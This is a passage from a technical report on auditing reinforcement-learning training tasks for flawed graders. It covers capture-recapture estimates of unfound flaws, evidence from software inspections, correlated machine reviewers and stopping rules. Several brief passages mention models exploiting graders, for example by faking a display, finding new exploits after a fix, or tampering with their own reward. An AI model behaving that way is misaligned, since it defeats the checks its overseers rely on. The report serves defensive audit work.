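The estimate depends on correctly matching the flaws that different reviewers report. Treating different flaws as the same raises the overlap and lowers the estimate, while failing to match identical ones does the reverse. Both mistakes are easy to make with reviewers' written descriptions, which have no exact identifiers. In the virtual-display task, two reviewers might each write "the model can fake the display" when one means a fake process and the other a fake package. In one of Theodoro's simulated environments, matching log entries by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value from 94.6% to 40.1%.

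The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes **no false findings**. A false finding lengthens one list but usually isn't on the other, so it raises the estimate. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They estimated how often its files use statements from other files by comparing a complete index with text search results. Only 81.8% of the search results were real, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.818). They note that this follows algebraically whenever one list is complete and correct. If both reviewers' lists are only 80% real and their false findings don't overlap, the estimate is 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times the true number.

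### Easy flaws and hard ones

Some flaws are easier to find than others, and this is the most serious problem because careful procedure can't remove it. A reviewer can see some flaws in one line of the grader, but can find others only by imagining work that nobody has submitted yet.

Suppose the tasks contain 60 flaws. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. The expected counts are:

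| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found by A | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Found by B | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Found by both | 14.7 | 0.3 | 15 |

Chapman's formula estimates the total number of flaws as 25 × 25 / 16 − 1 = 38. The reviewers have found 33, so the team would expect about 5 more, but 27 remain. Even the upper limit of the logarithmic interval, 54, is below the true total of 60.

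The estimate is low because A's list consists mostly of easy flaws. B finds 15 of the 24 flaws on it, or 63%, which suggests that B is much more thorough than the true average of 40%. In general, with independent reviewers of equal skill, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate comes out near

N / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the flaws' detection probabilities divided by their mean. Here the standard deviation is 0.3 and the mean is 0.4, so CV² is 0.56 and the estimate is 60/1.56 = 38.

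If the team could tell easy flaws from hard ones, it could estimate each group separately, and with these expected counts each estimate would be exactly 30. But there is a 74% chance that no hard flaw appears on both lists, in which case the estimate for hard flaws can't be calculated. The estimate also excludes flaws that no reviewer could find, such as an exploit that only a stronger model would discover. The team should therefore treat the result as a minimum if the reviewers have similar skills, the matches are correct and the findings are confirmed.

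### More than two reviewers

With three or more reviewers, the team can also see how many flaws were found once, twice or more often, and this gives some evidence about whether flaws differ in difficulty. Briand and colleagues describe four models:

| Model | Detection probability varies by flaw | Varies by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | No | Yes |
| Mh | Yes | No |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

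The letters come from wildlife research. The t stands for time, because animals are easier to catch on some days than on others, and the h stands for heterogeneity.

Suppose four reviewers check the same tasks and find 40 distinct flaws between them. Of these, 16 are found by only one reviewer, 10 by two, 8 by three and 6 by all four. Each reviewer finds 21 flaws.

Under Mt, a reviewer who found 21 of N flaws missed any given flaw with probability 1 − 21/N. The chance that all four missed it should match the share of flaws that nobody found:

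1 − 40/N = (1 − 21/N)⁴

The solution is about 43. (M0 gives the same answer here because all four reviewers found the same number of flaws.) But if all 43 flaws were equally easy to find, about 11 should have been found by exactly one reviewer and two or three by all four. The actual counts, 16 and 6, are both higher, which suggests that some flaws are harder to find than others.

The jackknife is an estimator for Mh. It asks how many flaws the team would have missed with one reviewer fewer. Dropping a reviewer loses the flaws that only that reviewer found, which is 16/4 = 4 on average, so three reviewers would have found 36. The jackknife assumes that the number of unfound flaws shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of reviewers. That gives

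N = D + f₁ × (t − 1)/t

where D is the number of distinct flaws and f₁ is the number found by exactly one reviewer. The result is 40 + 16 × 3/4 = 52.

The statistician Anne Chao's estimator for the same model also uses f₂, the number of flaws found by exactly two reviewers:

N = D + f₁² / (2f₂)

This gives 40 + 256/20 = 52.8. Many flaws found by only one reviewer and few found by two suggest that many remain unfound. With many reviewers, Chao's estimate is a lower bound, because differences in how hard flaws are to find can only push the true total higher. With a small number of reviewers, t, the expected number of unfound flaws is at least (t − 1)/t times Chao's estimate of that number, so with four reviewers the minimum total is 40 + 12.8 × 3/4 = 49.6.

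*Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses another of Chao's estimators for the Mth model. It starts with C, the estimated chance that one more finding would repeat a known flaw. The four lists contain 84 findings, of which 16 appear only once, so C = 1 − 16/84 = 0.81. Dividing the 40 known flaws by C gives 49.4, and a correction for differences between flaws raises this to 55.5.

The same 40 flaws can lead to an estimate of 43 or 55, depending mainly on whether the model allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. In an audit some almost certainly are, so the team should prefer Mh or Mth, though even these can give estimates that are too low. If four reviewers with the same detection probabilities as before looked for the 30 easy and 30 hard flaws, they would find about 40 of the 60. The jackknife would give an estimate of 48, and Chao's estimator about 47. Reviewing 80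 tasks four times would also take 240 of the team's 300 hours.

### How to run a double review

Most of the errors in the table of assumptions come from how people run the review, so the team can prevent them:

1. Save a copy of the tasks, graders and rollouts, and have both reviewers work from it. Any repairs go into a different copy.
2. Give both reviewers the same written definition of a flaw. For each finding, they record the task, the line or missing check responsible, an example of work that the grader scores wrongly, and the repair they would make.
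3. Keep their notes separate, and don't let them discuss the tasks until both have handed in their final lists.
4. Run the grader on each example and remove findings that it doesn't confirm.
5. Have a third person match the lists using a written rule, such as counting two findings in a task as the same flaw if one repair removes both.

Recording the proposed repair helps because the matcher can then try it. If A's repair also makes the grader handle B's example correctly, the two findings are probably the same flaw.

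A program can suggest matches first. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* linked two sets of crash records with a program that scored pairs on details such as the date, name and age. People then tried to match the records that the program left unmatched. An audit team should also check the program's matches, since false ones make the estimate too low.

Some matches will remain doubtful, so the team should calculate the estimate with and without them. If the reviewers' lists share 12 certain matches and 2 doubtful ones, the estimated total is 39.4 flaws without the doubtful matches and 34.0 with them.

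### Estimating without matching

Gadrich and Katriel's method needs only the number of flaws each reviewer found in each task, so there is no need to match one reviewer's flaws to the other's. If both reviewers tend to report more flaws in the same tasks, those tasks probably contain more, and how closely the two sets of counts move together shows what share of the flaws each reviewer detects.

Gadrich and Katriel assume that the number of flaws per task follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when flaws are scattered at random. If λ is the average number per task, A's counts average λp₁ and B's average λp₂. The covariance of the two counts is λp₁p₂, so

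λ = (A's average × B's average) / covariance

In the 80 tasks, A averages 24/80 = 0.30 flaws per task and B averages 20/80 = 0.25. If the covariance is 0.15, the estimate is 0.5 flaws per task, or 40 in all, which matches the Lincoln-Petersen estimate but is less precise. By Gadrich and Katriel's formula, the 95% range is 0.2 to 0.8 flaws per task, and the team would need about 2.3 times as many tasks to match the precision of capture-recapture.

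The Poisson assumption is a bigger problem for training tasks. Suppose the 40 flaws are in only 16 of the 80 tasks, with two flaws in eight of them and three in the other eight. The average is still 0.5 flaws per task, but the counts vary much more than they would if the flaws were scattered at random. This raises the covariance, so the method overestimates how thorough the reviewers were and estimates 19 flaws instead of 40, fewer than A found alone. The method is therefore better suited to flaws that occur independently, such as typing errors in answer keys, than to flaws that cluster in a few badly built tasks.

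## How accurate overlap estimates have proved

The two reviewers' lists led to an estimate of 39.4 flaws, but the team can't check that figure without knowing how many flaws the 80 tasks contain. Software engineers have tested such estimates by giving inspectors documents whose defects the engineers already knew. The estimates were usually too low, and often much too low with two or three inspectors.

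### From planted bugs to design inspections

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the method's use in software to 1972, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in a program before testing it. Suppose testers find 16 of 20 planted bugs and 40 real ones. If they find real bugs at the same 80% rate, the program had 50 real bugs. Critics objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers found only half of the real bugs, the program had 80, not 50. A team that plants known flaws to measure its reviewers faces the same problem.

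A year later, S. L. Basin replaced the planted bugs with a second tester, whose findings the team could compare with the first tester's. In 1992 Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the idea to software inspections, in which several people search a document for defects before meeting to discuss them. Inspections suit the method because the inspectors all read the same version and list its defects separately, so the estimate needs no extra reading.

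Eick's group used Mt, which treats all defects as equally easy to find. They reported on 13 inspections, most of which found between 20 and 50 defects. They had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This is a weak test, because inspectors who have all overlooked the same defects will find a low estimate plausible.

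### Eight documents with known defects

Briand and colleagues did a better test, using data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Groups of 12 and 13 software professionals read requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. Two documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, came from teaching material, and two came from NASA's satellite software. The experimenters revised the texts between the experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted eight documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight readers. The defects were real mistakes that people had made while writing the documents or discovered later in development, and the experimenters put them back before the inspections.

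To test teams of different sizes, Briand and colleagues formed every possible team from each document's readers. Six readers make 15 pairs, for example, or 20 teams of three. They then calculated each estimate's relative error:

relative error = (estimated defects − actual defects) / actual defects

They considered an estimator too inaccurate to be useful if its median error was more than 20% in either direction. They also recorded how widely the errors varied and how often an estimator gave no answer. The table shows the median errors of three estimators for small teams.

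| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 (all defects and inspectors alike) | −36% | −28% |
| Mt (inspectors differ) | −45% | −34% |
| Mh jackknife (defects differ) | −52% | −28% |

The Lincoln-Petersen formula belongs to the Mt model. If the team's estimate of 39.4 flaws were also 45% too low, the 80 tasks would contain about 71 flaws, and the reviewers would have missed 39 instead of 7.

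The jackknife does badly with two inspectors because it adds to the count only half of the defects that just one of them found. Its estimate therefore can't exceed 1.5 times the number found, and it must be too low if the pair found less than two-thirds of the defects. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) cites a review in which inspections found 57% of defects on average. If a pair found 57%, the jackknife estimate would be at most 86% of the true number.

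With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for easy and hard defects had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues had already advised in 1997 against using the method with fewer than four people. They recommended the jackknife for four inspectors and either the jackknife or Chao's estimator for five. In a 1998 study, Miller got reasonable results from some models with three inspectors, so four is a rule of thumb.

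Chao's estimator for Mh often came closer to the true number in small teams, but it sometimes produced extreme overestimates. The worst estimate from any method with three inspectors was 15 times the true number. Chao's estimator also gave no answer in 12.8% of cases with fewer than four inspectors, and in 3.9% with four or more, because it divides by the number of defects that exactly two people found, which can be zero. The jackknife always gave an answer with four or more inspectors in these tests, but its errors varied widely, so a small median error doesn't guarantee that any one estimate is close.

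Having more reviewers per task means covering fewer tasks. The 60 hours that give 80 tasks a second reviewer would give about 27 tasks three extra reviewers each. At half a flaw per task, those 27 would contain about 13 flaws. Briand and colleagues found that Chao's estimators became noticeably less accurate as the number of defects fell from 12 to 6, and 13 is barely above that range.

### Why the usual error is downward

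In the NASA data, allowing for differences in how hard defects were to find made the estimates more accurate. Also allowing for differences in inspectors' skill brought no significant further improvement. This suggests the estimates were low mainly because some defects were hard for everyone to find. But the inspectors were all experienced professionals, and skill could matter more in a group with more varied experience.

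The Lincoln-Petersen formula would underestimate the total number of defects by 45% if inspectors never noticed 45% of them and found the rest independently and with equal ease.

The real errors may have been even larger, because the count of "actual" defects included only those found during development or in the experiments.

Some tests did produce overestimates. In a 1998 experiment with programs written in C, Runeson and Wohlin found that the Mt estimate was consistently too high. They attributed this to the inspectors having already found nearly all the defects. When nothing is left to find, an estimate can't be too low, because it is never smaller than the number found.

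Estimates also come out too high when one list tends to contain what the other leaves out. Takamatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that searched for citations automatically, once by label and once by name. The name search found only 21.4% of the citations that the label search found, because an author who gives the label doesn't need to give the name. The small overlap implied that the searches had found only 27–35% of all citations. Nobody knew the true total, but the tendency to give only the label or only the name inflates the estimate of that total, as do false matches in the name search.

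Underestimates are usually the more harmful error in an audit because they encourage the team to train on flawed tasks, while overestimates lead to some unnecessary reviewing.

### Attempts to correct the estimates

Multiplying by a fixed factor might correct estimates that are reliably too low. Briand and colleagues tried this with eight documents, calculating the factor from seven and applying it to the eighth, for each document in turn. For an estimator that is typically 52% too low, the factor is about 1/0.48, or 2.1.

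The correction brought the median error across all documents to nearly zero, but it failed on individual documents. Estimates that had been badly low were still too low, and those that had been nearly correct became much too high. Multiplying an estimate by a factor *k* multiplies its variance by *k*², so the variance of the two-inspector jackknife rose 3.7-fold. The team therefore can't correct its estimate of 39.4 with a factor from an earlier audit unless it knows that the same share of flaws was hard to find in both audits.

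Another approach is to separate easy defects from hard ones. Wohlin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in 1995, on a text containing 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The first separated defects that more than 40% of the inspectors had found from the rest. This improved the estimates, though they were still too low. The second put defects found by exactly one inspector into a separate group, and it produced overestimates.

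Defects that only one person found have no overlap, so the lists alone can't show how many similar ones everyone missed. In the 1998 experiment, Runeson and Wohlin set that number from experience with earlier inspections. Their estimates were significantly better than ordinary Mt estimates on programs with 16 to 35 defects. This approach relies on the new programs resembling the old ones, so a team that has just bought tasks from a new vendor would have little relevant experience.

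Walia, Carver and Nagappan (2008), in *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates*, tested a wider range of estimators on data from 73 inspectors, far more than NASA's. They preferred sample-coverage estimators to the jackknife. Sample-coverage estimators start from the chance that another finding would repeat a known defect. The paper also calculated how many inspectors each estimator needs to come within 5% to 20% of the true number of defects. A later study, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, again found that sample-coverage estimators need the fewest inspectors. The best estimator evidently depends on the data, so a team with several reviewers should calculate both sample-coverage and jackknife estimates and treat a large difference between them as a warning.

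El Emam and colleagues tried the much simpler method of asking the inspectors. Thirty engineers at Bosch Telecom searched code using checklists and then estimated what share of the defects they had found. An engineer who found 15 defects and thought that was 75% of them had in effect estimated a total of 20. The median error of these estimates was zero. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced engineers estimated better.

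A median of zero means that overestimates and underestimates balanced out, but individual engineers could still be far off. The engineers' estimates led to better decisions than a policy of never inspecting a document twice, especially when the quality standard was strict. The study compared them only with that policy, so it can't show that they were better than overlap estimates. In a simulation of two inspectors, El-Emam and Laitenberger also judged overlap estimates by the decisions they led to, as well as by relative error. An estimate can be 30% too low and still lead to the right decision if the true number is far above the limit.

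Asking reviewers what share of the flaws they think they found takes almost no time, and the audit team should do it before they see each other's lists. If reviewer A thinks their 24 flaws are 40% of the total but the overlap suggests 60%, the team has a reason to ask what A thinks they missed. But reviewers under pressure to approve a batch may exaggerate how much they found, and they can't detect an exploit that hasn't occurred to them.

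### Counting missing log entries

In 2026 researchers began applying the method to AI systems. In Theodoro's study of unlogged agent actions, the interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs when the estimate compared the logs with the system's final state, but in only 10 when it used the two logs that failed together.

The successful estimate was also reasonably precise. An average run had about 23 actions that no log recorded, and the estimate of the true total was typically off by about 4. If the 23 runs excluded for technical reasons all counted as misses, the success rate would fall from 97% to 90%. The 277 runs also replayed many of the same recorded sessions. Theodoro roughly estimates the resulting design effect at 2.9, so the 277 runs may provide only as much information as about 95 independent runs.

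The width of the interval mattered too. A standard interval around Chapman's estimate, calculated from the same information as the main estimate, contained the true number in only 250 of the 277 runs, or 90%. The standard formula assumes that log entries disappear one by one, but an outage removes a whole block at once. The main estimate's interval was about a third wider to allow for this.

Theodoro also used the odds ratio α to measure how far each run departed from independence. In half of the runs, α was between 0.83 and 1.29. Intervals that allowed α to range from 1 to 1.5 contained the true number in 271 runs. For the two reviewers, the same range would give 8 to 12 unfound flaws before allowing for chance. But the logs and the final state missed actions for quite different reasons, and two reviewers with the same training could easily have a much higher α.

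In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs miss a fifth more of the actions that weren't visible in the final state. The intervals around the overlap estimates were barely wider than before, but they contained the true number in only 19% of trials. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that two reviewers are independent. Theodoro recommends checking how the records are produced, which for an audit means asking what each reviewer looks at and what both would overlook.

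Theodoro describes two other applications. Daishiro Hirashima used the method to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of web applications was, treating each angle of examination as a separate reviewer. Parit Kansal used judging models to estimate the number of wrong labels in a data set. Kansal's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found.

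This can happen whenever the lists barely overlap. If the two human reviewers had found 24 and 20 flaws but shared only 3, they would have found 41 between them, and the logarithmic 95% interval for the total number of flaws would run from 72 to 411. The team would learn that many flaws remained but could not plan repairs from so wide a range.

### When machine reviewers make the same mistakes

Running four machine reviewers takes little human time, which makes them attractive for this method, but shared blind spots can severely distort their overlap. Suppose a set contains 100 flaws and two reviewers each find 50. The table shows how much the estimate depends on which 50 each reviewer finds.

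| Relation between the two lists | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Really unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Mostly the same flaws | 45 | 55 | 56 | 45 |
| Mostly different flaws | 10 | 90 | 250 | 10 |

The pair that misses the most flaws appears to be the most thorough. It misses 45 flaws, but its estimate is only about one.

Language models share many mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three language models also repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by a second judging model, Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Jev returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning, which might have led it to make different errors. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of those errors.

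Those figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary cases because they cover only Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of ratings. Across all of Jev's errors, the repetition rate exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and by 9 on the seventh. The dependence is still substantial, and strongest where a machine seems most certain.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured what such dependence does to a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The nine models gave about as much information as two independent judges. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges under the design-effect formula. A team that entered nine such lists into a jackknife as if they came from nine independent reviewers would be far too confident in the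 result.

Running one model several times raises a different problem, because some of the findings may be false. Snyk (2026), a company that sells a security scanner, had models search the same code for vulnerabilities five times with identical instructions. The models consistently repeated the findings that matched those of Snyk's scanner. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run of five and 22 appeared in all five. The jackknife would estimate a total of 161 + 80 × 4/5 = 225. But nobody has established that the 161 findings are real vulnerabilities, so 225 estimates only how many different findings the models would eventually report.

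Different models don't always fail together. When Semgrep, another security company, had Claude Opus and Qwen 3.6 examine whole files for *Needles and haystacks*, each model found what the other missed. Such a pair would find more flaws than two similar models, but its small overlap would make the estimated total too high. Since the error can go in either direction, the team has to measure how its own machine reviewers overlap before using them for an estimate.

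### Pairing a person with machines

A person and a machine are probably a better pair than two machines. In the study of rubric judges, the models agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven sets that used graded scales. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement in the group that included Jev was 0.38 to 0.70 between models and 0.18 to 0.53 between models and people. Noisy human ratings could explain part of this gap, and disagreement alone doesn't prove that people and machines miss flaws independently.

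OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro can't show how accurate overlap estimates are, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks appeared on both lists and the same machine filter chose the tasks for both. Human and machine reviewers can also both be biased towards finding easy flaws. For example, both can easily notice a grader that prints its own answer key but have trouble noticing that a check is missing.

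The team can measure part of this dependence by adding two machine reviewers to a human review. It then uses the flaws the person found as a sample for comparing the machines. In this invented example, the team has confirmed every finding by running the grader.

| | Found by the person | Missed by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both machines | 12 | 10 |
| Found by only one machine | 4 | 4 |
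| Found by neither machine | 8 | Unknown |

Each machine found 26 flaws, and 22 were on both lists. The machines' lists alone give an estimate of 26 × 26 / 22, or about 31 flaws in total. That is too low, because the three reviewers have already found 38.

The two machines tended to find the same flaws. Of the person's 24 flaws, both machines found 12, neither found 8, and only one found the other 4. If those 4 are split evenly between the machines, the odds ratio is 12 × 8 / (2 × 2) = 24, whereas independent reviewers would have a ratio of about 1. The team should therefore merge the two machine lists. The merged list has 30 flaws, and the person also found 16 of them, so the estimated total is 24 × 30 / 16 = 45. The person and the machines found 38 between them, which leaves about 7 unfound. Theodoro's successful estimate also came from merging the two logs.

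This removes the error caused by the machines' dependence on each other, but it still assumes that the person and the machines are independent. If they all find the same easy flaws, 45 is too low. The machines' notes also have to stay separate from the person's.

### From documents to graders

The inspection experiments used requirements documents, program code and ordinary text, and the 2026 studies counted missing log entries, wrong labels and security findings. None of them tested the method on graders for training tasks, so the size of the errors may be different there. The cause of the usual underestimate almost certainly still applies, because flaws in graders probably vary even more in how hard they are to find than defects in a requirements document do.

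*Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) argues that the models need testing on naturally occurring defects before anyone relies on them in real development. It uses two inspections of requirements documents that came from a university project course and later guided the programming.

An audit team can run a similar test on its own tasks by restoring the original flaws in graders it has repaired and giving those graders to reviewers who haven't seen them. Comparing the overlap estimate with the number of restored flaws would show how far off the method is for these reviewers and this kind of task. Having four people review ten such tasks would take 30 hours. The test would still make the method look more accurate than it is, because the team can only restore flaws that somebody has found.

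## Dividing the hours and deciding when to stop

Random, targeted and double review all draw on the same 300 hours. The table gives a reasonable split for this team.

| Use | Reviews | Hours | What the team loses by cutting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 150 | 112.5 | Precision. With 70 reviews, a 20% flaw rate would have a range of 12–31% instead of 14–27% |
| Targeted review | 170 | 127.5 | Repairs. In the risk-weighted example, reviewers found about twice as many flawed tasks per review as in a random draw |
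| Second reviews of tasks in the random sample | 80 | 60 | A measure of what reviewers miss. From reviewer A's list alone, the team would project 1,800 flaws instead of about 2,950 |

The random sample already reaches most families, so 60 of the targeted reviews can go to one contrasting task in each family. The other 110 can go to tasks with suspicious rewards, tasks that a machine screen flagged, and repaired graders.

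### When another split is better

If only 1% of tasks are flawed, 150 random reviews will find one or two flawed tasks on average, and none at all 22% of the time. The 80 double-reviewed tasks would contain about one flawed task, too few for an overlap estimate. In that case, the team should keep the random sample for its upper limit on the flaw rate (the rule of three), use about 20 of the 80 second reviews on planted flaws, and move the other 60 to targeted review.

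A different split makes sense if a single severe flaw would spoil the run, for example by teaching the model to tamper with its own reward. A random sample of 150 tasks has only a 2.5% chance of including any particular task. The second reviews would do more good on the most heavily used graders. If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of catching the flaw, two reviewers have an 84% chance and three have a 94% chance.

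If the tasks fall into a few large families, the team should read the graders much more thoroughly. Suppose 6,000 tasks fall into six families of 1,000, each with one grader. Three people could each spend five hours on every grader, which takes 90 hours. The remaining 210 hours are enough for 280 ordinary reviews of tasks picked at random within the families. These reviews look for flaws in single tasks, such as wrong answer keys.

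### Moving hours during the audit

After every 40 targeted reviews, the team should compare the share of tasks found to be flawed with the share found by random review. If the last 40 found 6 flawed tasks (15%) and random review finds 20%, the ranking no longer helps. With only 40 reviews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%, so the ranking may not be worse than chance. But if it still led reviewers to tasks with a 30% flaw rate, they would find six or fewer only about 2% of the time.

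Both rates should cover the same kind of task. Once the team has repaired the spreadsheet script, the relevant comparison is the random sample's rate for the other tasks, which is 20 in 140, or 14%. Using this rate doesn't change the conclusion here, but a yield of 18% would look bad compared with 20% and slightly useful compared with 14%. The team should also consider how many tasks each finding affects.

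If the ranking stops helping after the 60 family reviews and the first 40 others, the team can make repairs and then use the remaining 70 targeted reviews for a new random sample.

### Stopping rules in document screening

Researchers gathering medical evidence and lawyers looking for documents they must disclose also have to decide when to stop screening, as Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023) describe in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*. A program ranks the documents by predicted relevance, and they read from the top. Researchers can test a stopping rule on old collections in which people have already judged every document.

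*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) simulated screening 30 times on each of 94 collections. The table shows how often each stopping rule found at least 95% of the relevant documents.

| Stop when | Average share of documents read | Runs that found at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the unread documents shows that few relevant ones remain | 82% | 100% |
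| Readers have read about half the documents | 53% | 95% |
| 400 documents in a row are irrelevant | 52% | 96% |
| 200 documents in a row are irrelevant | 41% | 89% |
| Finds reach 95% of the upper end of Chao's estimate | 40% | 70% |
| Finds reach 95% of Chao's estimate itself | 23% | 10% |

An audit team shouldn't expect the same savings. With the best ranking method, a reader who knew exactly when to stop would have needed only 22% of the documents on average to reach 95%. The signals that missed most of the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro suggest that rankings of flawed tasks can be much worse.

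### Stopping when the estimate falls below a limit

Suppose the team decides before the audit that it will train only if the upper end of the 95% range for the flaw rate is below 5%, or 300 tasks. The 5% threshold is a judgement, because the training experiments described earlier don't establish a safe flaw rate. The rule also assumes a random sample and a reasonable estimate of the share of flawed tasks that reviewers miss. Seventy clean random reviews put the upper end at 4.2% if reviewers catch every flawed task, but at about 7% if they catch only 60%. In the second case, the team would need about 100 clean reviews to get below 5%.

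In tests by Bron and colleagues, using the upper end of the range around Chao's estimate, instead of the estimate itself, raised the success rate from 10% to 70%. That is still disappointing for a nominal 95% interval, although the runs that missed the target often came close.

The team can sometimes stop estimating early because the decision is already clear. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested rules that stop once the documents read contain enough information for a decision. These rules greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases led to the same conclusion as the full evidence. In the audit, 12 flawed tasks in the first 60 random reviews would put the lower end of the range at 12%. The team would know it had to make repairs before training, and could postpone the other 90 random reviews until afterwards. It should choose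 these checkpoints in advance, because checking after every review creates many more chances to stop on a lucky result.

A poor alternative is to stop once the number of flawed tasks found reaches the total projected from the first sample. The team projected 1,200, with a range of 860 to 1,630. If there are only 860, the team will review every task without reaching 1,200, and if there are 1,630, it will stop with 430 unfound.

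Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how often this rule works for 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with a first sample of 1,000. It both finds 95% of the relevant documents and saves some reading only 23% of the time. Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, judged it reliable in only 2% of 35,000 simulated screenings. They counted even one missed study as a failure, but the rule missed more than one in 36% of the simulations.

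### Stopping when reviewers find nothing new

The easiest rule is to stop after a run of reviews with no new flaw. It assumes that the unread tasks resemble the recent ones and that reviewers are still checking as carefully as before. A short run is weak evidence that few flaws remain. If 5% of the unread tasks are flawed, even reviewers who miss nothing will get 20 clean reviews in a row 36% of the time.

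Two studies from 2018 tested this kind of rule in crowdtesting, where companies pay online workers to try out software and report bugs. Both used the same 46,434 reports from 218 projects on a Chinese platform. In the first, Wang and colleagues compared eight rules. The simplest, which stopped after about 20 reports in a row without a new bug, did best overall. In the median project, it found 91% of the bugs with 49% fewer reports. But in 19 projects, reports of new bugs nearly stopped and then rose sharply, and all eight rules tended to stop too early.

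In the second study, *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), Wang, Yang and colleagues stopped when the number of bugs found reached a capture-recapture estimate that had stayed the same for two batches of reports. With this rule, they found a median of 100% of the bugs and saved 30% of the reports. The share of bugs found varied widely between projects, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

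The second rule has the advantage of letting managers choose the target, but it isn't clearly more accurate than the first. When the researchers set the target at 85% of the estimated total, the rule found a median of 90% of the bugs and saved 51% of the reports, almost the same as the first rule. Both studies counted only the bugs reported by the end of a project, so neither measures how many bugs went unreported.

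The simple rule has done less well in document screening. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row missed the 95% target in 39% of the runs by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rule found at most 53% of the relevant documents in the worst 5% of runs. Stopping after 200 or 400 did better in the tests by Bron and colleagues, who also used a different ranking method and left out collections of fewer than 500 documents. No single length suits every collection, since Kempny and colleagues found that the streak needed to avoid missing any study averaged 2% of the documents in one collection and 31% in another.

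The rule also doesn't account for how many tasks remain unread. If 2% of the unread tasks are flawed, that means 20 flawed tasks when 1,000 are unread and 110 when 5,500 are.

### Sampling the unread tasks after repairs

A more reliable rule is to draw a fresh random sample from the tasks that nobody has reviewed. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen use such a sample to test whether people have found a chosen share of the relevant documents. Their method first works out the smallest number of unfound items that would mean the target has been missed:

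K = (items found so far / target share) − items found before the sample + 1, rounded down

It then calculates the probability that the sample would contain so few relevant items if K remained. If that probability is below 5%, people can stop.

Suppose reviews and code searches have found 800 flawed tasks, and 5,000 tasks remain unreviewed. The team wants to be confident that it has found at least three-quarters of all the flawed tasks, so K is 267. If 267 of the 5,000 were flawed, a random sample of 55 would contain none of them only 4.8% of the time. So the team can stop after 55 clean reviews, which is within the 70 it has left. If the sample turns up one flawed task, the team needs 86 reviews in total. If the earlier estimate of 1,200 flawed tasks is right, about 400 remain. The 55 reviews should then include about four of them, and the team should carry on.

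The test works even if the ranking is poor, though the team will have to read more tasks. It assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the team needs about 90 clean reviews instead of 55. The test covers only unread tasks, so the team has to check repaired ones separately, especially since models often find another exploit after a fix.

In tests on 21 document collections, the rule missed its 95% target in 3.3% of runs, within the 5% it allows, and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the most recently read documents as if they were a random sample missed the target in 1% of runs and saved 17%.

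The savings are small because high targets are hard to prove when relevant items are rare. One collection had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. After readers had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents remained, and the test had to rule out three or more relevant ones among those. To do that, a random sample would have to cover about 3,200 of the remaining documents and contain no relevant ones. An audit team that can do only 400 reviews therefore needs a lower target, or a limit on the flaw rate instead.

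### Planting known flaws

The team can adapt Mills's planted bugs by putting known flaws into copies of some tasks and mixing them into the ordinary queue. Suppose it plants 20 flaws, and reviewers find 14 of them along with 35 real flaws. If they find real flaws at the same 70% rate, the reviewed tasks contain

35 × 20 / 14 = 50 real flaws

and about 15 remain unfound. With only 20 planted flaws, the detection rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so the total could be anywhere from 41 to 73. As a stopping rule, the team might require reviewers to find at least 18 of the 20.

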